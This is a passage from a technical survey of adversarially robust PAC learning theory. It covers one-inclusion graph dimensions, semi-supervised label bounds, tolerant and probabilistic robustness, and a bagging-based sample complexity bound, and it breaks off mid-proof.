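In ordinary learning, the one-inclusion graph gives an optimal expected error. This result does not carry over directly to robust learning, because its proof assumes the test point comes from the same distribution as the training points, and here the adversary chooses the test point. The graph also depends on the test point, so two perturbations of the same input can lead to different graphs and different predictions, at least one of which is wrong.

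The remedy in the 2022 paper is a single graph that does not depend on the data. For a fixed number $n$, its vertices are all the datasets of $n$ labelled examples that some classifier in $H$ fits with no robust error. An edge joins two datasets if they share $n-1$ examples and the remaining ones, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$, have opposite labels and a common perturbation $z$. Each edge is named by its $z$, so two datasets may have several edges between them.

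An orientation gives every edge a direction, and any orientation defines a learner. The learner receives $n-1$ training examples and a test point $z$. It makes two lists, the first of every dataset that adds an example $(x,1)$ with $z \in U(x)$ to the training set, and the second of every dataset that adds an example $(x,0)$ with $z \in U(x)$. An edge named $z$ joins each dataset in the first list to each dataset in the second. If all these edges at some dataset point towards it, the learner predicts the label of that dataset's added example. The two lists cannot both contain such a dataset, because the edge joining the two datasets would have to point both ways.

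Now suppose that the $n$ examples of a dataset $v$ are the truth, and hide each in turn. If every edge that belongs to the hidden example $(x,y)$ points towards $v$, the learner predicts $y$ at every $z$ in $U(x)$ and makes no robust error. The number of robust leave-one-out errors is thus at most the number of examples in $v$ with at least one outgoing edge, which Montasser and colleagues name the adversarial out-degree of $v$. It counts examples and not edges because a second successful perturbation of the same input does no further damage. As in the classical argument, the expected robust risk after $n-1$ examples is therefore at most

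$$\frac{\text{largest adversarial out-degree}}{n}.$$

With the thresholds at 1.2 and 1.6, the dataset $\{(-5,0),(1,0)\}$ has an edge to $\{(-5,0),(1.8,1)\}$. The example $(-5,0)$ has no edges, because neither threshold gives label 1 anywhere near $-5$. A dataset that contains the example $(1,0)$ twice has no edges, because one copy rules out the threshold at 1.2. At most one example per dataset has an edge, so every orientation gives an expected robust risk of at most $1/n$.

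### A learner within a factor of four of the best

The best learner of this kind uses an orientation that minimizes the largest adversarial out-degree. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for every $H$ and $U$, this learner's worst-case expected robust risk with $2m-1$ examples is at most four times that of any other learner with $m$ examples. If some learner guarantees an expected robust risk of at most 1% from 1,000 examples, this one guarantees at most 4% from 1,999.

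The proof turns any competitor into an orientation of the graph with $n=2m$. For each dataset $v$, it trains the competitor on $m$ random draws from $v$. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the trained competitor makes a robust error on the $t$-th example of $v$, given that this example was not drawn. If $p_t(v)$ is below one half, the proof directs all edges of that example towards $v$.

No edge is assigned to two datasets. Removing the example on which $v$ and its neighbour $v'$ differ leaves the same training data, so the competitor gives their common perturbation $z$ the same label in both cases. That label is wrong for either $v$ or $v'$, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 and cannot both be below one half.

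An example can have an outgoing edge only if $p_t(v) \ge 1/2$, so the out-degree of $v$ is at most $2\sum_t p_t(v)$. An example stays out of the $m$ draws with probability at least one half, which costs another factor of 2:

$$\text{out-degree of } v \;\le\; 4\sum_{t=1}^{2m}\Pr[\text{robust error on example } t] \;\le\; 8m\cdot(\text{competitor's worst-case risk}).$$

Dividing by $2m$ gives the factor of four.

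By this theorem, any upper bound on the expected error of any robust learner also holds for this learner, up to constants. The theorem contains no logarithm or dimension.

### The dimension 𝔇 and its logarithms

Montasser and colleagues then condensed the graph into a single number. $\mathfrak D$ is the largest $n$ for which some finite part of the graph on datasets of size $n$ resists every orientation, in the sense that some dataset always has an adversarial out-degree of at least $n/3$. They proved that $H$ is robustly learnable with respect to $U$ exactly when $\mathfrak D$ is finite. In the realizable setting, the sample complexity is at least of order $\mathfrak D/\varepsilon$ and at most of order

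$$\frac{\mathfrak D}{\varepsilon}\log^2\frac{\mathfrak D}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the examples so far, direct calculation gives these values:

| Class and adversary | $\mathrm{VC}_U$ | $\mathrm{RS}_U$ | $\mathfrak D$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers, any input into any other | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Halfspaces, all but ten coordinates corruptible | 10 | 10 | 10 to 30 | infinite |
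| Thresholds at 1.2 and 1.6, shifts up to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Touching intervals | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Columns of three points | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

$\mathfrak D$ is always at least $\mathrm{RS}_U$. If $H$ robustly shatters $n$ pairs, choosing one example from each pair gives $2^n$ datasets, and each dataset has exactly one edge per example to another dataset in this collection. Under any orientation, each edge adds one to the out-degree of one of its endpoints, so the average out-degree is $n/2$. Without an adversary, $\mathfrak D$ lies between $d$ and $3d$.

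The lower bound of order $\mathfrak D/\varepsilon$ comes from the same conversion of a learner into an orientation, except that one example in the dataset now has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the rest share $\varepsilon$. (One step of the published proof multiplies by a probability where it should divide. Correcting it makes the constant smaller but leaves the order unchanged.)

Both logarithms in the upper bound come from the boosting step. By definition of $\mathfrak D$, some orientation of the graph gives a learner with expected robust risk at most $1/3$ from $\mathfrak D$ examples. The proof then lowers this risk to $\varepsilon$ with the same boosting as the 2019 agnostic reduction. The number of rounds contributes one logarithm, and the compression bound contributes the other. At $\mathfrak D=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants and $\delta$, the two logarithms raise the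 bound from 1,000 examples to about 48,000.

This argument gives no evidence that the problem itself requires the logarithmic factors. They would disappear from the expected error if, for every $n$ above $\mathfrak D$, some orientation had out-degree below a constant times $\mathfrak D$, as happens in ordinary learning with $d$. The definition of $\mathfrak D$ guarantees only an orientation with out-degree below $n/3$.

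The agnostic bound, $\mathfrak D\log^2(\mathfrak D/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ plus a term in $\delta$, comes from the 2019 reduction and inherits its two logarithms.

### Is 𝔇 a usable measure?

The definition of $\mathfrak D$ mentions only finite parts of its graph, although the whole graph is usually infinite. Rado's selection principle, a compactness theorem from 1949, guarantees that if every finite part has an orientation with small out-degree, then so does the whole graph. A finite collection of inputs and classifiers can also show that $\mathfrak D$ is at least a given number, provided one can check whether a classifier is constant on a whole set $U(x)$. Evaluating classifiers at finitely many points would not be enough, since $U(x)$ can be infinite. It was not obvious that any such measure had to exist, because Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2019 that some learning problems have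 none.

A much stronger objection is that $\mathfrak D$ is hard to compute. Bounding it from above requires a good orientation of every finite part, and a part with 100 edges has $2^{100}$ orientations. Even with 100 possible inputs, there are about $3.5\times10^{16}$ candidate datasets of size 10. The general upper bounds on $\mathfrak D$ in the 2022 paper therefore come from sample complexities that were already known. For halfspaces, the compression theorem gives an upper bound of order $d^2$ up to logarithms, and when the perturbations are balls in a standard norm, the result of Cullina and colleagues lowers this to order $d$.

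The measure also comes close to restating the question. The smallest achievable out-degree is, up to constants, the best possible error multiplied by $n$, so $\mathfrak D$ is roughly the number of examples needed for a robust risk of $1/3$. By contrast, the VC dimension of intervals can be worked out in two lines without reference to learners. The equivalence is still useful for proofs, since it reduces a question about all learners to one about directing edges.

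Montasser and colleagues expected simpler equivalent measures to exist and stated three conjectures. The first is that the sample complexity is of the same order as the full-degree dimension, with constants that may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so a proof would not settle the logarithms in $1/\varepsilon$. The full-degree dimension is the largest $n$ for which some finite part of the graph gives every example in every dataset at least one edge. Its definition does not use orientations, and it equals $d$ when there is no adversary. The conjecture is not immediate because one example can have edges to many neighbours, and directing all of them outwards causes only one error.

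The second conjecture is that for every $n$ there are a class and a perturbation map with $\mathrm{RS}_U$ bounded by a constant but $\mathfrak D \ge n$, so the robust shattering dimension would not characterise learnability. A parallel with multiclass classification suggests this. An older multiclass dimension, defined by complete cubes in the corresponding graph, does not characterise learnability, but one defined by looser structures does. Robust shattering also requires a cube, in which $a_i$ has the same partner whatever the other examples are, while in the full-degree dimension the partner may change with the rest of the dataset.

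The third conjecture is that $\mathfrak D$ is at most a constant times $d$ for every class and perturbation map. Montasser claims to prove this in a preprint of August 2026.

All these measures apply to binary classification. Attias and Hanneke study real-valued predictors in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (2022). In ordinary learning of such functions, the fat-shattering dimension is the counterpart of the VC dimension.

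### Labelled and unlabelled examples

Although $\mathrm{VC}_U$ fails as a measure of the total number of examples, it does determine how many of them need labels. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, gave the learner a second sample of inputs without labels. In the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}_U + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

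labelled examples are enough, together with about as many unlabelled ones as an ordinary robust learner would need labelled ones. By the 2022 characterisation, that second number is of order $\mathfrak D/\varepsilon$ up to logarithms. The total amount of data is thus about the same as before, but most of it needs no labels. A nearly matching lower bound shows that $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is the right measure for the labelled part.

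The touching intervals show why unlabelled data can reduce the number of labelled examples needed. With $n$ pairs instead of infinitely many, a fully supervised learner needs at least on the order of $n$ labelled examples. It has to find out which input of each pair occurs in the data, because that determines the right label for the touching point. Unlabelled inputs show this just as well, and every classifier in the class agrees on the labels of these inputs, so a constant number of labelled examples and order $n$ unlabelled ones are enough.

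The general learner works in two stages. It first uses the labelled examples to find a classifier with small ordinary error, then labels the unlabelled sample with that classifier and runs a supervised robust learner on the result. The first stage needs few labelled examples because a perfectly robust classifier must be constant on $U(x)$ for practically every input $x$ in the data. The learner can therefore treat any classifier that is not constant on $U(x)$ as having no label at $x$, and the largest set of inputs that $H$ still shatters under this rule has size $\mathrm{VC}_U$. For the same reason, a learner can achieve small ordinary error even when $d$ is infinite if some classifier in $H$ is perfectly robust on the data, though again only if the learner is improper.

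Unlabelled data bring no comparable saving in ordinary distribution-free learning. For robust learning, a saving was already known under one family of distributions, the Gaussian model, where one label was enough. This theorem extends the saving to the worst case.

The saving in labelled examples is smaller in the agnostic setting. Let $\eta$ be the lowest robust risk in $H$. To reach $\eta + \varepsilon$, a learner needs at least on the order of $\mathrm{RS}_U/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples, however many unlabelled ones it has. Attias and colleagues show that $\mathrm{VC}_U/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples, up to logarithms, are enough to reach $3\eta + \varepsilon$. They also show that with only a constant times $\mathrm{VC}_U$ labels, no learner can guarantee a multiple of $\eta$ below $3/2$. At $\eta = 0.01$, the looser target adds two percentage points to the guaranteed error. At $\eta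 = 1/3$, it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

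## Relaxed goals and the logarithms they carry (2022–2025)

By 2022, the upper bounds for arbitrary infinite perturbation sets depended on either the dual VC dimension $d^*$ or the dimension $\mathfrak D$, which is hard to compute. Several groups found simpler bounds by asking for slightly less than full robustness. One relaxation compares the learner with classifiers that face a stronger adversary, and another ignores a small share of the perturbations.

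### Tolerance

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, studied perturbation sets that are balls. The adversary can move an input by up to $r$, but the learner only has to match the best classifier in $H$ against an adversary who can move it by up to $(1+\gamma)r$. If $U(x)$ is the smaller ball and $V(x)$ the larger one, the requirement is

$$R_U(\text{output}) \;\le\; \min_{h\in H} R_V(h) + \varepsilon.$$

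They argue that nobody knows exactly how large a harmless perturbation can be, so a learner need not aim for one precise radius.

This benchmark can be much weaker than the usual one. In the earlier example, the number 1 has label 0 and the number 3 has label 1. For $r = 0.9$, the threshold at 2 has zero robust risk. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the stronger adversary can move numbers by up to 1.08 and turn both examples into 2, so the benchmark rises to one half, which a learner that always outputs 0 can meet.

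### A finite cover in place of the ball

The slack lets a finite set of points replace the infinite ball. The simplest version of the argument is in the 2025 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues. Let $C$ be a set of points such that every input is within $\gamma r$ of some member of $C$, and let $C(x)$ be the members that lie in $V(x)$. The learner runs RERM with the sets $C(x)$ as the perturbation sets to get a classifier $\hat h$. It then gives a new input $z$ the label that $\hat h$ assigns to the member of $C$ nearest to $z$.

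Suppose this output is wrong at some $z$ in $U(x)$, and let $c$ be the nearest member of $C$. Then $c$ is within $\gamma r$ of $z$, and $z$ is within $r$ of $x$, so $c$ belongs to $C(x)$ and $\hat h$ mislabels it. Every robust error of the output is therefore an error of $\hat h$ on the finite sets:

$$R_U(\text{output}) \;\le\; R_C(\hat h).$$

Since $C(x)$ is a subset of $V(x)$, the lowest $R_C$ in the class is at most the lowest $R_V$. The learner has to handle at most $k$ perturbations of each input, where $k$ is the largest size of $C(x)$, so the bound of order $d\log k$ on the robust loss class applies.

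On the number line with $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the integers are a suitable cover, and $V(x)$ is an interval of length 3 that contains three or four of them. For images whose $p$ pixels can each change by up to $r$, a grid gives at most $4^p$ points. In general, a good cover has about $(1+1/\gamma)^p$ points, up to a constant factor per dimension, so for $\gamma$ up to 1 the factor $\log k$ becomes

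$$p\,\log(1+1/\gamma).$$

For Euclidean balls an evenly spaced grid is a less efficient cover, and Ashtiani and colleagues get $p\,(\log(1+1/\gamma) + \log p)$ with it.

With 784 pixels and $\gamma = 0.5$, $\log k$ is at most about 1,090, even if brightness is a real number. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the realizable RERM formula then gives about 5 million examples, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning. Reducing the slack $\gamma$ tenfold, to 0.05, raises this bound on $\log k$ to about 2,420, which only about doubles the number of examples. By contrast, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

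### From exponential to linear dependence on the dimension

The first tolerant learner, from 2022, imitates a method common in practice. It moves each training input to a random point of $V(x)$, runs an ordinary learner once on the result, and smooths the classifier by outputting, at each input, the majority label within distance $\gamma r$.

Smoothing works because of a comparison of volumes. For every $z$ in $U(x)$, the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$ lies inside $V(x)$ and takes up a share $(1+1/\gamma)^{-p}$ of it. If the classifier is wrong on at most a third of that share of $V(x)$, it is wrong on at most a third of each small ball, and the majority label is right on all of $U(x)$. By Markov's inequality, this holds for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples if the ordinary error on the moved data is at most

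$$\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\,(1+1/\gamma)^{-p}.$$

The learner therefore needs on the order of $(1+1/\gamma)^p\,d/\varepsilon$ examples. Including the 3, the extra factor at $\gamma = 0.5$ is 27 in two dimensions and $3^{785}$ for the 784-pixel images. The theorem also requires some classifier in $H$ to have zero robust risk at the larger radius. (For other metrics, the doubling dimension, a measure of how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball, replaces $p$.)

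Without slack, the method can fail no matter how much data it has. Suppose the adversary can move a number by any amount less than 1, and the data are $-1$ and $1$ with opposite labels. Only a threshold at exactly 0 is robust. A learner that puts its threshold halfway between the nearest perturbed points of opposite labels almost surely misses 0, so its robust risk is one half. Smoothing over a symmetric interval does not fix this because it does not move the threshold.

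In the same paper, Ashtiani and colleagues reduced the exponential dependence to a linear one by adding smoothing to the 2019 compression method. They boost classifiers over the sets $V(x_1),\dots,V(x_m)$ until the vote is wrong on at most a fraction $\beta/m$ of all the sets combined, where $\beta = \frac13(1+1/\gamma)^{-p}$. The vote is then wrong on at most a fraction $\beta$ of any one set, and smoothing corrects the remaining errors. Boosting reduces the error exponentially with the number of rounds, so $18\ln(2m/\beta)$ rounds are enough. For 784 dimensions, $\gamma = 0.5$ and a million examples, that is about 15,800 rounds.

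It takes about $d$ training examples to specify each classifier in the vote, up to logarithms, so the sample complexity is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,p\log(1+1/\gamma) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

again up to logarithms, with $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the agnostic setting. The dual dimension does not appear, because the vote may be wrong on a small part of each set before smoothing. The 2019 vote had to be right at every single perturbation.

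### Proper learning for regular classes

Both of these learners are improper. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions under which RERM itself works. They allow perturbation sets of any shape with diameter at most $D$, and define the larger set $V(x)$ as all points within distance $\lambda$ of $U(x)$. For balls of radius $r$, $\lambda$ corresponds to $\gamma r$.

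They first show that without slack, proper learning can fail even for a natural class. In the earlier example with halfspaces and a circle, a proper learner could succeed by choosing a halfspace that contains the whole circle. They rule this out by allowing only halfspaces whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin, and by making the circle's radius slightly larger than that distance. They divide the circle into arcs, one for each choice of $m$ out of $3m$ inputs, and let $U(x_i)$ consist of the arcs whose choice includes $x_i$. Every allowed boundary cuts the circle, so every classifier makes robust errors on at least $m$ inputs. Proper learning from $m$ examples then fails as it did with private points.

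With slack, proper learning succeeds if the class is regular, meaning that every point lies in some ball of a fixed radius on which the classifier's label is constant. Halfspaces and classifiers with sufficiently smooth boundaries are regular, but a classifier that labels an isolated point differently from its surroundings is not. If a regular classifier is wrong at a perturbation, it is wrong on a small ball containing that perturbation, and a fine enough cover has a point in that ball. The learner does not need to smooth its output because regularity prevents isolated errors.

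The learner enlarges all perturbation sets by a random distance between $\varepsilon\delta\lambda/7$ and $\lambda$, then runs RERM. The randomness is useful in the agnostic setting, where the lowest training error can jump at particular distances. This error lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as the sets grow, so it cannot jump at many distances. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, it rises by at most $\varepsilon/3$ over the last $\varepsilon\delta\lambda/7$ of the chosen distance. The resulting bound is

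$$O\!\left(\frac{d\,p}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{pD}{\varepsilon\delta\lambda}\right).$$

The published proof assumes that the constant balls have radius $\lambda$. If a class is regular only at a smaller radius, that radius must replace $\lambda$ in the logarithm.

In the circle example, part of the improvement comes from the weaker benchmark, which is easier for the tolerant learner to match. Once the arcs are much shorter than $\lambda$, every point of the circle is close to at least two arcs. Every allowed halfspace therefore fails on more than $m$ of the enlarged sets, so no classifier in the class is perfect on any $2m$ of the inputs.

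### Proper learning still fails in general

Tolerance cannot replace regularity. Ashtiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that for balls in any dimension, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance. The private points at 0.4, 10.2 and 20.1 illustrate why. If the adversary's limit grows from 1 to 1.5, each classifier still fails at the same centres, so the benchmark does not change.

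Their own construction works for every radius. A classifier that fails at a centre $x_j$ has its own sequence of points, $x_j + r/q$, $x_j + r/q^2$ and so on. Each classifier uses a different prime $q$, so no two share a point. The sequence converges to the centre, so even an adversary with a tiny budget can reach some of its points.

Smoothing removes isolated points because they have no volume. The simplest learner in the 2025 paper therefore does not need regularity. It runs RERM on the larger sets $V(x)$ and outputs the majority label within distance $\gamma r$. Ashtiani and colleagues call this learner almost proper because its output is a smoothed version of one member of the class.

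The analysis again uses a finite set in each $V(x)$, but the learner does not have to construct it. The set is an $\eta$-net, which contains a mislabelled point whenever a classifier in $H$ is wrong on a share of at least $\eta$ of $V(x)$. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some $z$ in $U(x)$, then $\hat h$ is wrong on more than half of the small ball around $z$. With $\eta = \frac13(1+1/\gamma)^{-p}$, this is enough for the net to contain a mislabelled point. The net has about $d/\eta$ points, so in the realizable setting the learner needs

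$$\frac{d\,\big(\log d + p\log(1+1/\gamma)\big) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples up to logarithms. In the agnostic setting, the proof requires the learner to minimise errors on the finite sets themselves, so it has to know them. The grid version satisfies this and also removes the $\log d$.

The same paper simplifies learning from unlabelled data. For every labelling of $n$ unlabelled inputs, the learner runs RERM and keeps the result if it has no robust error on the larger balls. This leaves at most about $n^{\mathrm{VC}_V}$ candidates, where $\mathrm{VC}_V$ is the largest number of inputs whose larger balls can be shattered by $H$. The learner then needs labelled examples only to choose a good candidate, so the number it needs depends on $\mathrm{VC}_V\log n$. This number still grows with $d$, but only logarithmically, because $n$ has to grow with $d$. The procedure is impractical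 because there are $2^n$ labellings to try.

### Ignoring a small share of the perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, keep the radius fixed and relax the definition of an error. They draw perturbations at random, for example uniformly from $U(x)$, and count an example as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a share $\rho$ of them:

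$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\Pr_{z\sim U(x)}[h(z)\ne y] > \rho\,\Big].$$

At $\rho = 0$, this differs from the robust risk only in ignoring errors of zero volume.

They prove that for every $\rho_0$ between 0 and $1/2$ there is a class whose sample complexity is of order $\log(1/\rho_0)$ at $\rho = 0$, but constant for $\rho$ between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$. The class whose members fail on exactly $m$ of $3m$ centres can show this behaviour if each private point is replaced with a small private region. Each centre's ball must hold $N = \binom{3m-1}{m-1}$ of these regions, so each region takes up a share $1/(2N)$ of the ball, and $\rho_0 = 1/N$. This construction assumes that the data contain only centres.

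At $\rho = 0$, every private region causes an error, and a proper learner with $m$ examples has an expected risk of at least $1/4$ on some distribution, as before. Since $\log_2 N$ is about $2.75m$ for large $m$, the learner needs at least on the order of $\log(1/\rho_0)$ examples. The class has $\binom{3m}{m}$ members, so the union bound for finite classes shows that a number of examples of this order is also enough in the realizable setting. Once $\rho$ reaches $\rho_0$, no private region is large enough to count. All members then have the same risk, so the learner needs no data to choose among them.

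For $m = 5$, each ball holds 1,001 regions. Full robustness requires more than five examples, but a learner that may ignore 0.1% of the perturbations needs none. For $m = 10$, ignoring about one in ten million is enough.

The logarithm in this example arises because the learner must choose a member of the class, since an improper learner could output 1 everywhere without data. A positive $\rho$ does not make every class easier to learn. For any given $\rho$ below 1, proper learners still cannot learn the class that Raman and colleagues built.

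In high dimension $p$, even a small positive $\rho$ can remove most of the protection. For a linear classifier and a Euclidean ball of perturbations, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so it hardly changes the score. Robey and colleagues calculate that ignoring the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations multiplies the effective radius by about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)/\sqrt p$, where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\rho$. For $\rho = 0.01$ and $p = 784$, the effective radius is about 8% of the original.

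Their experiments show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, their network classified 88.6% of test images correctly on at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 82.9% for the next best method. Under projected gradient descent attacks, its accuracy was 0.7%, while the best adversarially trained network reached 50%. Probabilistic robustness is therefore much better suited to random perturbations than to an adversary who searches for the worst one.

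### What the relaxations still offer

In an August 2026 preprint, Montasser claims a bound of order $d/\varepsilon$ for full robustness, without $p$ or $\gamma$, using a majority vote of RERM classifiers. If the claim is right, tolerance is no longer necessary to avoid the dual dimension. The factor $p$ had already looked avoidable for $\gamma = 1$, where Ashtiani and colleagues cite a 2021 result that does not depend on $p$, though its learner receives all test inputs together.

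The tolerant learners differ from a vote in what they output and what training requires:

| Tolerant learner | Training | Output | Agnostic guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb and smooth | One ordinary learner, random perturbations | One smoothed classifier | No |
| Boosting and smoothing | Many classifiers from small subsets | A smoothed vote | Yes |
| Randomly enlarged RERM | One RERM run | A member of the class | Yes, for regular classes |
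| RERM and smooth | One RERM run | One smoothed classifier | No |
| RERM on a grid | One RERM run on grid points | One classifier, rounded to the grid | Yes |

Perturb and smooth has the weakest requirements, because it never searches for a damaging perturbation. But it needs exponentially many examples in $p$, so this advantage is limited to low dimensions. The method also relies on the perturbation sets being balls. For sets of arbitrary shape, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a learner that can only sample perturbations may need on the order of $(D/\lambda)^p$ samples, so they assume RERM is available for the enlarged sets.

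A single RERM run takes less computation than the many runs behind a vote, but it can still take a great deal. On the grid, checking one 784-pixel image can require evaluating up to $4^{784}$ points. Smoothing moves some of the computation to prediction, where the learner has to estimate a majority label. If at most a third of the small ball has the wrong label, about 83 random points are enough to find the correct majority at one input with 99% probability. Guaranteeing this for many inputs at once takes more points.

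## Bagging gives a bound linear in the VC dimension (August 2026)

For arbitrary infinite perturbation sets, the compression proof gives a bound that contains the product of $d$ and the dual dimension $d^*$. The bounds for tolerant learners that avoid $d^*$ depend on the dimension of the input space. Montasser claims to remove both factors with a much simpler learner, which runs RERM on many random subsamples and takes a majority vote.

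### The learner and its guarantee

The learner repeats the following steps $N$ times, where $N$ is of order $d^* + \log(1/\delta)$:

1. Choose a length $t$ at random between $m/4$ and $m-1$, and keep only the first $t$ training examples.
2. Draw $t$ examples from these at random with replacement. Such a draw is a bootstrap sample.
3. Run RERM on the bootstrap sample.

It then outputs the majority vote of the $N$ classifiers. Apart from the random prefix, this is Breiman's bagging with RERM as the base learner. In the realizable setting, the theorem states that for every class, perturbation map and distribution,

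$$R_U(\text{vote}) \;\le\; C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a universal constant. On the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples are therefore enough, which matches the lower bound for ordinary learning.

The theorem requires only that RERM be deterministic, so that the same sample always gives the same classifier. It holds however badly RERM chooses among the classifiers with no robust training errors. It therefore covers the private-point classes, on which a single RERM run fails.

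### Many classifiers rarely fail at the same perturbation

Let $\hat h_S$ be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample $S$ of size $m$. It may be wrong somewhere in $U(x)$ for a large share of inputs $x$, but different samples can lead to mistakes at different perturbations. The proof looks at the perturbation where mistakes are most frequent:

$$a(x,y) = \max_{z\in U(x)} \Pr_S\big[\hat h_S(z)\ne y\big].$$

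The key lemma is that few examples have a large $a(x,y)$. For every $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[a(x,y)\ge\theta\big] \;\le\; \frac{c}{\theta^2}\cdot\frac{d}{m}.$$

To prove it, let $\varphi(x)$ be the perturbation of $x$ at which RERM errs most often (or one that comes arbitrarily close, if there is no maximum). This choice depends on the distribution and the RERM rule, but not on the sample. We replace each classifier $h$ in $H$ with the function that maps $x$ to $h(\varphi(x))$. If these functions shatter some inputs, then $H$ shatters the corresponding points $\varphi(x)$, so the new class has VC dimension at most $d$. The size of $U(x)$ does not affect this bound, because each input now has only one perturbation.

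RERM correctly labels every perturbation of its training examples, including $\varphi(x)$, so it acts as an ordinary consistent learner for the new class. It errs at $x$ with probability $a(x,y)$. The second-moment lemma used to analyze the majority of three bounds the average of $a(x,y)^2$ by $c\,d/m$, and the claim follows from Markov's inequality.

The rest of the proof uses a constant $\theta$, so the square affects only the constant in the final bound.

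The same argument does not work for a single RERM classifier, because the adversary chooses $z$ after seeing it. The map $\varphi$ would then have to depend on the sample, and the errors could be as varied as the robust loss class allows.

### Counting leave-one-out errors

A learner can resample its own data, even though it can't draw fresh samples from the unknown distribution. When example $i$ is left out of a list of $n$ examples that some member of $H$ fits robustly, the exact bagged vote runs RERM on every possible bootstrap sample of size $n-1$ from the remaining examples.

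Compare this with drawing $n-1$ examples from the whole list. Such a draw misses example $i$ with probability $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is at least $1/e$. If the draw includes it, RERM makes no mistake on $U(x_i)$. For every $z$ in $U(x_i)$, therefore,

$$\Pr_{\text{whole list}}[\text{error at } z] \;\ge\; \frac1e\,\Pr_{\text{list without } i}[\text{error at } z].$$

If the vote without example $i$ is wrong at some $z$ in $U(x_i)$, at least half of its classifiers are wrong there, so under the uniform distribution on the whole list, $a(x_i,y_i)$ is at least $1/(2e)$. By the key lemma, at most a fraction $4e^2c\,d/(n-1)$ of the examples in the list reach this bound. The number of robust leave-one-out errors is therefore at most a constant times $d$, regardless of the list's length.

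No such bound holds for a single RERM. One counterexample has 101 centres with label 1 and one classifier for each centre. Each classifier outputs 0 at a private point of its centre and 1 everywhere else, so the VC dimension is 1. The list contains the first 100 centres, and RERM always picks the first classifier, in the order of the centres, that has no robust training error. If centre $i$ is left out, RERM trains on the other 99 and picks the classifier that fails on centre $i$, so it makes 100 leave-one-out errors in total.

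A bootstrap sample misses each of the 99 centres with probability 0.37. RERM picks the classifier for centre $i$ only if the sample includes all earlier centres. This condition always holds for the first centre, and it holds with probability 0.63 for the second, 0.40 for the third and less for the rest. The bagged vote is therefore wrong only on the first two centres.

Since any example in a random list is equally likely to be the new one, the expected robust risk of the bagged vote is of order $d/m$.

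The same count proves the 2022 conjecture that the graph dimension $\mathfrak D$ is at most a constant times $d$. In the global one-inclusion graph, the edges for each example in a dataset of $n$ examples are directed towards the dataset if the bagged vote on the other $n-1$ examples makes no robust error on that example. As in the 2022 proof of the factor of four, the vote uses the same $n-1$ examples for two neighbouring datasets, so no edge gets conflicting directions. Any remaining edges can be directed either way. The adversarial out-degree is at most the number of leave-one-out errors, which is below $n/3$ once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d$.

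The bagging theorem does not remove the logarithms from the bounds in terms of $\mathfrak D$. For halfspaces with all but ten coordinates corruptible, $d$ is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee, although $\mathfrak D$ is at most 30.

### Prefix averaging

A small expected error does not guarantee a small error with high probability. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) showed this for the one-inclusion learner. One remedy is to train on about $\log(1/\delta)$ separate parts of the data and keep the classifier that does best on held-out examples. But the resulting bound multiplies $d$ by $\log(1/\delta)$, while the optimal bound only adds them.

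Montasser uses a better method from Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*. Let $f_t$ be the predictor trained on the first $t$ examples. Suppose that the learner ignores the order of its examples and makes at most $M$ leave-one-out errors on any realizable list of up to $m$ examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average risk of $f_t$ over $t = m/4,\dots,m-1$ is at most

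$$4.82\left(\frac Mm + \frac1m\ln\frac2\delta\right).$$

The proof tests each $f_t$ on example $t+1$ and lets $W$ be the total number of mistakes. It goes through the data forwards to bound the sum of the risks in terms of $W$, then backwards to bound $W$.

Going forwards, example $t+1$ is fresh for $f_t$, so given the first $t$ examples, the probability of a mistake is exactly the risk of $f_t$. The actual number of mistakes is unlikely to be far below the sum of these probabilities. With the constants that Montasser chooses, a Chernoff bound for such sequences gives

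$$\sum_t R(f_t) \;\le\; 1.44\,W + 1.85\,\ln\frac2\delta$$

with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.

Going backwards, suppose we know which examples are the first $t+1$ but not their order. Each of them is equally likely to be number $t+1$, and $f_t$ trains on the others. At most $M$ of the $t+1$ choices lead to a mistake, so its probability is at most $M/(t+1)$. Knowing which later predictors made mistakes doesn't change this, because they ignore the order of their training examples and so reveal nothing about the order of the first $t+1$. The expected mistakes, added up in this way, come to at most

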